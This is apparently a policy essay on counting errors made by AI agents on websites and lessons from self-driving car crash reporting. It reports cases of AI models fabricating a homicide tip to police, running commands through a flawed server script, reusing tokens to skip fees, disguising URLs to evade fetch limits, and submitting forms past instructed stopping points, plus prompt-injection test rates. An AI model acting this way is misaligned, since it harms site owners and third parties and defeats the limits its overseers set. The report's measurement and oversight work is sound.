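| Final message | "I ordered one cartridge" | Reads the message | Nothing |
| Three days later | Nothing | Two parcels | A return and a refund |

A reviewer who read the agent's log would probably conclude that the first click had failed. The shop's records include both orders but not the fact that the user wanted only one cartridge. The user can't compare the result with the request until the parcels arrive.

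Many shops attach a one-time code to each order page and ignore a second order with the same code, so the agent's two clicks would do no harm there. The error rate therefore depends partly on how well the sites are built, and an agent can look more reliable because its users shop at better-built sites.

Form submissions are harder to check than purchases because no parcel arrives and the user may see only a confirmation page. If the agent put a false statement in the form, whoever reads the form may be the only person who could notice.

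### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performed them. The instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but they did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic acknowledges this in its report, which ABC News quotes in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

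One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about open homicide cases. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a tip about a real killing. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and said it had seen someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model invented the sighting and that the site didn't describe the perpetrator. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

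The tip went into the department's records, and the email that should have alerted staff went to a spam folder. No one reviewed the tip, and it never reached investigators. The police have not explained why the email went to spam.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September while reviewing old test transcripts, 72 days after the model sent it. The company stopped the test the same day, according to the police account in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. Officers then found the submission in the tip records. Anthropic says it shared the finding as soon as it completed its technical review. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

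For those 72 days, Anthropic had the text of the tip in its logs and the police had it in their records, but neither knew that an AI model had sent a false tip. To a detective who opened it, it would have looked like a tip from an anonymous witness. The model sent it during Anthropic's own test, so there was no customer who might have complained.

The case is also hard to classify. Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks and had not forbidden it to submit forms, so a reviewer who checked only for broken instructions might not have counted the submission as an error. But a user can't authorize an agent to give the police false information. When an agent acts on someone else's site, a reviewer should therefore also ask whether the site's owner would reasonably object.

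The harm was small, mainly because of a spam filter. The tip still counts as a consequential error because it was a completed action, unlike a command that a safeguard blocks. It belongs in the count with a low severity grade and a note about what limited the damage.

Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. Its explanation may be right, since the whole task was to produce examples. But the police received a first-person statement about a murder with nothing to mark it as an example.

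### What Anthropic searched and what it found

The tip was one of several cases in the report that Anthropic published on 9 October. The company's review began in July with cybersecurity evaluations, then expanded to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests where Anthropic had deliberately provided access. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), reviewers first looked for incidents as severe as the break-ins the company had already reported, found no more, and then looked for milder cases.

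Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories:

- **Running commands on someone else's server.** Claude Mythos Preview needed a scientific tool on a university's site but couldn't reach it. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, found a flaw there and ran commands through it.
- **Submitting sensitive forms.** This category includes the police tip and forms on a government website.
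- **Reaching restricted data.** Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the required fee. In another case, it found tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to contact the server behind the map directly.
- **Using link shorteners.** Claude disguised web addresses with a shortening service to get around limits on its own tool for fetching pages.

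In the fee case, the agency lost money and the user could have benefited. A researcher who simply received the data would have had no reason to report an error, so most cases of this kind will not appear in user complaints.

Anthropic had told Claude to fill in government forms and stop before the final step, but several times Claude submitted the form anyway, "expecting there to be an additional confirmation page." Novaknown also relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents sent 20 visa applications through a State Department form, reportedly one in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Counting each form separately gives 20 errors, but the 19 from August may have had a single cause.

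Anthropic's report doesn't include enough data to calculate an error rate. Rijo notes that it omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, and the share of runs with such behaviour. The company had published the size of its July and September searches, so it could presumably have done the same here. For the form errors, though, the number of times Claude reached a form's final step would be a better denominator than the total number of transcripts, because most transcripts may not involve a form.

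The cases also come from evaluations and internal use, where Claude may have had stranger tasks and fewer safeguards than a customer's agent would. Few customers ask an agent to invent a task on a random page, but they do ask agents to fill in forms and wait for approval, so the confirmation page mistake could easily happen to them.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works. The new tools blocked every case in the report in the company's tests, but that is weak evidence that they would block cases nobody has found yet.

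Other companies' disclosures are no more complete. Bot Mutiny summarizes a report in The Verge that during a security test in May, Google's Gemini got into three real companies' websites by guessing. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

### Error rates from tests of browser agents

The best-known measurement comes from the system card for Operator, an agent with its own web browser that OpenAI released in January 2025. OpenAI ran an early version without safeguards on 100 tasks meant to resemble ordinary use, such as buying a product or writing an email. The agent made 13 errors that left something in an undesirable state. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were irreversible or possibly severe, and included emailing the wrong person and setting a medication reminder for the wrong date.

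With only 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 21% for all errors and 2% to 11% for the five worse ones. OpenAI also chose the tasks by guessing what people would do with the agent, before it had many users. The model is long out of date, so the figures are useful mainly as an example of reporting errors with a denominator and two levels of severity.

OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation before actions such as purchases and emails, and estimated that this cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks involving risky actions, the agent asked for confirmation 92% of the time. The benefit of such a safeguard depends on the user as well:

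Errors that remain = errors without confirmation × (1 − share where the agent asks × share the user catches).

If the agent asks before 92% of its errors, users must catch about 98% of those for total errors to fall by 90%. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, total errors would fall by 13%. Users of browser agents would probably catch a share somewhere between 13.6% and 98%. A request like "Send this email to Anna Smith?" is easier to judge than a line of code, but people who get many requests a day may still approve them without checking.

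More recent reports often describe errors without giving a rate. In a 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took risky actions in computer-use settings without asking. It had sent unauthorized emails "in some rare instances", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. "Rare" could mean one task in 100 or one in 100,000. Anthropic did publish monitoring rates for Mythos Preview, but they cover all the model's internal work and don't separate out actions on websites.

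When Anthropic began a trial of its Chrome extension in August 2025, it reported that attacks using hidden instructions had succeeded in 23.6% of 123 test cases without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. One attack was an email instructing the agent to delete the user's messages. Every test case contained a planted attack, so the rate in ordinary browsing would be far lower unless pages with such attacks are common.

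Failure rates on web benchmarks don't measure how often agents make consequential errors. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue, Qi and colleagues tested agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites, and Operator completed about 61%. An agent that gives up at a login page fails the task without harming anyone, and an agent that buys the right item twice may still pass.

### Four ways to look for errors

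The safest method is to test agents on copies of websites. WebArena, a benchmark from 2023, has working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites, which researchers can reset after each run. They can also inspect the copies' databases, which a live site would not allow. But copies contain only the problems their builders thought of. If a copied form has a confirmation page that the real one lacks, an agent that relies on that page can pass the test and still make a mistake on the real site. Anthropic has moved some of its evaluations offline, which protects real sites but makes errors of this kind harder to find.

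Researchers often score these tests by checking the final state. For the ink cartridge, they might check whether an order for the right model exists. That check would pass even if the agent had placed two orders, and it would miss a newsletter subscription the agent accepted along the way. Comparing the whole database before and after the run would reveal both errors. On a live site, outsiders have to judge the result from screenshots. Xue and colleagues' automatic judge agreed with people about 85% of the time, which is accurate enough to compare success rates but much too inaccurate to measure errors that occur once in 1,000 tasks.

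User surveys can cover many products and include losses that don't appear in any agent's log. But they depend on people noticing an error, remembering it and knowing that the agent caused it. They also miss people who stopped using agents after a bad experience, unless the survey includes former users. Even a perfect survey of users would leave out harm to third parties, such as the Philadelphia police.

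Refunds and payment disputes are more reliable than memory because they leave dated records. But people return goods for many reasons, and few would dispute a $3 overcharge. A shop could compare agents' purchases with people's. If customers returned 12% of the items that agents bought and 10% of the items they bought themselves, the difference might be due to agents' errors, or to agents buying more of the things people often return, such as shoes. Disputes can take months to arrive, so recent purchases seem to have fewer problems than they do. Refunds and disputes also miss errors that don't involve a purchase, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

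Site owners are best placed to notice harm to themselves and their visitors. For example, the operator of da.gd, the link shortener that Claude used, contacted Anthropic. But owners can report only what they notice and recognize as an agent's work. The Philadelphia police didn't notice the tip, and at least two of the organizations that Claude broke into during cybersecurity tests didn't notice the intrusions. Incomplete forms and duplicate orders are even less likely to attract attention, because people produce them every day.

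### How a site can recognize an agent

A program can identify itself by putting its name in each request, but any other program can use the same name. A program that identifies itself honestly may also be blocked. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes tests from September 2026 in which the writer Adrian Saxton tried to have Claude Code read a range of websites. CNN refused the request that identified itself as Claude but returned a normal page to an ordinary request. The tests were small and informal and covered reading pages, not making purchases, but they show why an agent's maker might prefer not to identify it.

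Agents that run in the user's browser are especially hard to recognize because they use the user's login and internet connection. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, alleging that the shopping agent in its Comet browser was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser.

Signed requests make a false name much harder to use. They rely on a pair of linked keys, one secret and one public:

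1. The agent's maker keeps the secret key and publishes the public key at a known address on its own website.
2. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign parts of each request, such as the name of the site and the time.
3. The site looks up the public key and checks the signature, which nobody without the secret key could have produced.
4. The site stores the agent's identity with the order, message or form.

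A signature expires quickly, so someone who copies it can't use it for long. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, defines how to sign web traffic, and a proposal called Web Bot Auth adapts it for automated visitors. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which succeeded Operator in 2025, signs its requests this way.

A signature proves which company's software sent the request, but not who the user was, what they asked for or whether they approved the action. If the signature also covers a digital fingerprint of the form's contents, the site can later prove what the agent sent.

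If Anthropic had signed its test traffic and the police had checked for signatures, the tip would have arrived with an AI company's name attached. The police could then have set it aside automatically or asked Anthropic about it in July.

### Matching the two sets of records

Signatures also let a site count the orders or forms that agents submit, which gives the denominator for an error rate. Comparing the site's records with the agent's logs reveals the errors. To match the two, both must contain a shared reference, such as an order number that the agent saves or a random identifier that it sends with each submission.

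| | Agent's log has a submission | Agent's log has none |
|---|---|---|
| **Site has a record** | Compare the record with the user's request | Unnoticed submission, or a gap in the log |
| **Site has no record** | Failed submission, possibly with a false report | Nothing to compare |

Suppose a shop has 100,000 orders from one company's agents, and the agents' logs contain 99,750. Matching them one by one shows that 99,600 orders appear in both, so the shop has 400 orders that the agents never recorded, and the agents recorded 150 that don't exist. Comparing only the totals would show a difference of 250.

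If the 400 unmatched orders are duplicates like the second ink cartridge, they are all errors. Reviewers then compare a random 1,000 of the 99,600 matched orders with the users' requests and find five with the wrong item or quantity, which suggests about 500 such errors among all the matched orders. That brings the estimate to about 900 wrong orders in 100,000, or 0.9%. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.6% to 1.6%, because the estimate rests partly on five cases. The 150 missing orders are a separate problem, and reviewers should check what the agents told those users.

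This estimate would require data from both companies, because the shop doesn't have the requests and the agent's maker doesn't know about the unrecorded orders. They could match their records using random identifiers and a few details of each order, without exchanging names or screenshots, which often contain personal data. A larger obstacle is that both companies may dislike the result. An outside auditor could do the comparison and publish only the totals.

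Matching works less well for harm that depends on what a message means. Even if a police department and an AI company agreed that an agent had submitted one tip, someone would still have to read the tip to find out that it was false.

### Counting final actions

Errors on websites are best measured against the number of actions that change something on the site: purchases, form submissions, messages and account changes. Clicks are a poor denominator because their number depends on the site's design. If agents make 50 wrong purchases in 10,000 and each purchase takes 20 clicks, the rate is 1 in 4,000 clicks. If the shop spread its checkout over more pages and doubled the number of clicks, this rate would halve, but just as many customers would receive the wrong goods.

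The denominator of an error rate should include every final step that an agent reached, whether it went ahead, stopped to ask or left the page. Dividing errors by completed actions doesn't work when the correct behaviour is to stop. If agents are asked to fill in 1,000 forms and leave the final click to the users, but submit 20 by mistake, all 20 completed submissions are errors and the rate is 100%. Dividing by the 1,000 times an agent reached the final step gives a much more informative rate of 2%.

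Each kind of action also needs its own error rate. A user can usually return a purchase but can't unsend a message, and changing a recovery address can lock someone out of an account. If an agent sends 10,000 harmless messages and makes 100 purchases, ten of them wrong, its overall error rate is about 0.1%, but its error rate for purchases is 10%.

A single action can affect many people, so the record should also include the number affected. An email sent to the wrong mailing list is one error, but it may reach 5,000 strangers. Publishing how many errors harmed people other than the user would be especially valuable, since those people didn't choose to use an agent and often can't tell that one was involved.

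## What self-driving car reporting teaches about counting errors

Self-driving cars also make rare errors that can harm strangers, and US regulators have collected reports of them for more than ten years. California's first reporting scheme produced a number that many people misread, and the state has abandoned it. A federal scheme collects crash reports but not the miles driven. Calculating a usable crash rate required both crash counts and mileage, along with several corrections that would also matter for agents.

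### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report each year how far the cars had driven and how often they had "disengaged". Justia's *California Code of Regulations* defines a disengagement as a shutdown of the self-driving mode because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately.

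Miles driven per disengagement became the basis for ranking companies. For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) listed 13,219 miles for Waymo, 12,221 for General Motors' Cruise, about 1,700 for the start-up Zoox and 118 for Apple. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it did not intend the reports for comparing companies, but they were the only standardized public measure of the technology.

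Waymo's 8% lead over Cruise meant very little. The averages came from 110 disengagements for Waymo and 68 for Cruise, so chance alone could easily explain the gap. Cruise also did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo tested on easier suburban roads as well.

The choice of roads can affect a car's reported disengagement rate more than the quality of its software does. Suppose a car disengages once every 5,000 miles in the city and once every 50,000 on the freeway. A company that tests only in the city reports 5,000 miles per disengagement. If it does 80% of its driving on freeways instead, it reports about 17,900 with the same car.

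Companies also counted disengagements differently. Nvidia included those at the start or end of a drive, Nissan did not, and Cruise listed only those from "planned tests", according to Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*. Apple's numbers improved greatly when it switched, midway through one year, from reporting even routine software warnings to reporting only significant disengagements, according to *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*

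The ranking also rewarded test drivers for not intervening. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that drivers would feel pressure when deciding whether to act. A company could make the same mistake with coding agents by rewarding developers who rarely interrupt the agents.

Even a consistent count of disengagements would not have measured crashes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* compares the best 2019 rate, 76 disengagements per million miles, with an estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles for US cars in general. This roughly 16-fold difference doesn't measure relative danger, because test drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy or caution, as Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt explained in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*.

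The companies were not always consistent in criticizing disengagement rates. In a 2019 blog post, Waymo called for measures beyond disengagements but also announced that its disengagement rate had halved (Reuters, 2020).

### What California requires now

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must now report:

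- system failures that caused a test driver to take over
- driverless cars stuck in a traffic lane until someone drove or retrieved them
- hard braking during tests
- miles driven in self-driving mode
- crashes, in the federal format.

The hard-braking rule in the text adopted by the California DMV has a precise trigger. It applies when a car on a road with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour slows by at least 3 metres per second, while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Software can check these conditions without human judgment. The rule for system failures still requires judgment, because the company has to decide whether the driver took over because of a failure or just to be careful.

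During testing, a company must file a report even for a month without events, which lets the DMV tell that month apart from one with a missing report.

The new reports cover some errors that crash counts miss. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The DMV had previously learned of such stoppages only from news reports and social media.

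### The federal crash-reporting order

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered named companies to report certain crashes. It amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The order covers self-driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person stays alert.

The table summarizes the deadlines in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025.

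| Result of the crash | Self-driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage over $1,000 | Following month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Following month | No report |

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. The deadline runs from the time a company hears of a crash, even through an unverified complaint or a news story. Late or false reports can lead to fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

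A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without this window, a company could leave out crashes in which the software switched itself off just before impact. In 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its self-driving system shutting down.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Without these, outside researchers may not be able to tell which software was driving or what went wrong.

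The public data also contain duplicates. Several companies could be responsible for the same car, and earlier versions of the order required each of them to report the crash. Now one report is generally enough unless another company has different information. NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a shared identifier, but the identifier can be missing or wrong.

Some companies hear about a larger share of their crashes than others do. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks after it happened, from a social media post, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

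The order doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so the data can't give a crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organization, asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location. NHTSA declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), describing the order as an early-warning system for defects rather than a way to compare technologies. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people tend to treat data collected for monitoring as if they were designed for ranking systems.

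### What a comparison with human drivers required

Waymo has the mileage that the federal data lack. Its researchers have used it to compare the company's cars with human drivers in peer-reviewed studies, which involved several steps:

1. Add up the miles driven with no person at the wheel.
2. Sort crashes by severity, such as any injury, an airbag deployment or a serious injury.
3. Find the human rate for crashes of the same severity, using police records from the same areas.
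4. Correct the human rate for crashes that nobody reported to the police.
5. In later studies, adjust the human rate for where in each city Waymo's cars drive.

Correcting for unreported crashes has a large effect. NHTSA has estimated that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. If police records show two injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, the corrected rate is 2 ÷ 0.68, or about 2.9. A robotaxi rate of one injury crash per million miles would be 50% lower than the human rate before the correction and 66% lower after it.

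Comparing crashes of similar severity matters at least as much. In its study of the federal data, IIHS excluded 25% of the unique records, for example because a person was driving or there had been no crash (IIHS, 2026). It then excluded 78% of the remaining crashes because they were milder than those people typically report to the police. Only about one record in six was comparable with a police-reported human crash, so counting every record would have made the self-driving crash rate look about six times as high.

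Waymo's study of 7.14 million miles found about 80% fewer injury crashes and about 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. A 2025 study of 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo's own figures for 127 million miles up to September 2025 show a 91% reduction in such crashes.

Waymo's employees did the analysis behind these results, and outsiders can't fully check it without the company's data. Lin and colleagues accept that a company's involvement may be necessary but call for transparent methods and independent replication. The results apply only to the places and conditions in which Waymo drove. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. Crash rates also leave out other harm, such as cars blocking the road in a power cut.

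Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far the cars must travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance is 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million), or about 275 million miles. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

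### A reporting scheme for agents

The car schemes suggest four requirements for counting agents' errors.

A mandatory reporting trigger should describe an outcome, such as "data permanently lost" or "message sent to the wrong person", because companies can interpret "unsafe behaviour" as they like. As with cars, an allegation should be enough to start the reporting deadline. The window between the agent's activity and the harm needs to be much longer than the 30 seconds used for cars, since a script written by an agent may delete files weeks later.

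Companies that run agents should report the number of sessions and irreversible actions in the same filing as the errors, for the same products and period. They can usually count sessions and actions automatically, and they should file these totals even in months with no known errors.

Companies should report errors using the same fixed severity levels. If one company reports every overwritten file and another reports only lost databases, their totals can't be compared. Each report should therefore state what was lost and whether anyone could restore it.

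NHTSA checks for missing reports by comparing companies' reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, though it has declined to require independent verification. A similar check for agents could use hosting companies' records of customers who asked to restore data after an agent deleted it. Suppose a regulator finds 50 such cases, and only 30 of them, or 60%, appear in the agent maker's reports. If the maker reported 300 deletions in total, and those are also 60% of all deletions, the true number is about 500.

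Outside records can also reveal false or incomplete reports. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a human driver knocked the person into its path. Cruise lost its driverless permit after claims that it had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

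A scheme with these features could use different reports for different errors:

| What to report | Form | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss, or harm to someone other than the user | One record per error | 5 days |
| Damage that the user could undo | Totals by type | Monthly |
| Dangerous actions that a safeguard blocked | Separate totals | Monthly |
| Sessions and irreversible actions, by product and model version | Totals | Monthly, even with no errors |

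The scheme also has to specify who reports. The PocketOS deletion involved Anthropic's model, Cursor's editor and Railway's hosting. If each company filed its own report, the data would contain duplicates, as the early federal crash data did. The company that runs the agent could file the report, and the others could add information under the same identifier.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

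Software work has no common unit like the mile, so a regulator would need several denominators to calculate error rates. Even then, the regulator would have no records of human developers deleting databases comparable to police records of human drivers' crashes.

Crashes also happen on public roads, where witnesses, police and insurers may record them. If an agent deletes a company's database, only that company may know, and it might prefer to keep quiet. An outside check would therefore find a smaller share of agents' errors than of crashes, and probably the more noticeable ones.

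Agents' software can change every week, so a yearly error rate may combine dozens of versions. California now asks for the software version on its permit forms so that it can track risks by version, according to the DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). To do the same, agent makers would need to record the version of the model, the surrounding software and the permission settings.

Agents have one advantage over cars in that they accumulate use much faster. If a version runs a million sessions a day, three days without an error would put the upper limit on its error rate at 1 in a million. But this works only for errors that people or software detect within days. If a developer discovers an oversized cloud database six months later, the version that made the error may no longer exist.

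### What AI incident laws leave out

Existing AI laws focus on much more serious events than most agent errors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

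The Replit and PocketOS deletions would fall far below these thresholds, as would the 48,218 lost files, the false tip to the Philadelphia police, duplicate orders and almost all false reports of success. Even a $500 million loss from a wiped database would not be reportable on its own if nobody was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A shorter deadline would not make ordinary database deletions reportable. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor could check for missing incident reports, but an audit of a company's safety procedures would not have to count agents' errors.

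The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, including serious harm to property or the environment as well as death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. The duty to report applies to high-risk systems, which don't include ordinary coding agents, and to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. For these models, a destroyed company database might qualify if regulators treat lost data as serious harm to property, but a wrong purchase or a few lost files would not.

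The California, New York and EU reporting rules cover individual incidents and do not require companies to report how many sessions their agents ran, so even full compliance would not give an error rate.

### The cost of reporting more

NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours to prepare, and that companies spend 19,208 hours a year on the whole scheme. A similar scheme for agents could take far more time. If agents ran a billion sessions a year and caused hard-to-reverse damage at the rate Tang and colleagues found, about 5 per 10,000 sessions, the 500,000 reports would take a million hours at two hours each. Reporting all damage, at 667 per 10,000 sessions, would take about 133 million hours.

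Individual reports therefore make sense only for severe errors, and perhaps only for those that cause more than a certain loss. Software could count the rest with little work per error, though someone would still have to check samples for mistakes. NHTSA made a similar choice in 2025, when it stopped collecting many reports of minor collisions because they seldom helped its investigations. To measure an error rate, however, a regulator still needs to know how many minor errors occurred, even if it doesn't need a description of each one.

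Wider reporting could also expose private code and customers' data, so public records should leave out names and full traces. Publishing totals carries less of this risk, but it could create the same bad incentive as the disengagement league table. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will report more errors than one that waits for complaints. If customers or regulators punish the higher number, companies will have a reason to search less. Companies should therefore publish each total with an estimate of the share of errors their search finds. An auditor could test that estimate by planting known errors in the logs.
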